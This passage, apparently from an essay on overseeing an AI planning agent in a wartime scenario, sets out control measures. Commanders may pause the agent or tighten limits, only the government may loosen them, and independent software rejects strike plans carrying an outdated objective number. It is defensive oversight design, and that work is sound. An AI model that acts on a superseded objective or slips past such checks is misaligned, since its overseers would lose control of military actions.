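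That procedure took months in 1951, but Blue has three days. The staff can save time by letting more people tighten the objective than loosen it. Blue's commander may immediately pause the agent, add a forbidden area or lower the risk cap. Only the government may raise *V* or lift a limit, whereas MacArthur lifted one on his own authority. Tightening can also do harm, for example if a pause leaves a company without artillery support. The commander's changes should therefore lapse after a few hours unless the government confirms them. A speech or social media post by the head of government does not change the objective until someone with authority turns it into an order.

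For the change on the second day, the record might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | Objective 4, replacing objective 3 |
| In force | Hour 30 to hour 42 |
| Change | Value of holding the river reduced from 100 to 20 |
| Reason | Negotiators have agreed on most of the border |
| Approved by | Defence minister, at hour 29 |
| Effect | Plan B replaces plan D |

The number also allows a check that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Every plan carries the number of the objective it was made for, and separate software compares that number with the current objective's number before passing any order to a unit. If the agent sends a strike plan marked "objective 3" at hour 31, the software rejects it. Aircraft that took off at hour 29 need a recall order, so the staff should also keep a list of actions already under way and the last moment at which each can be stopped.
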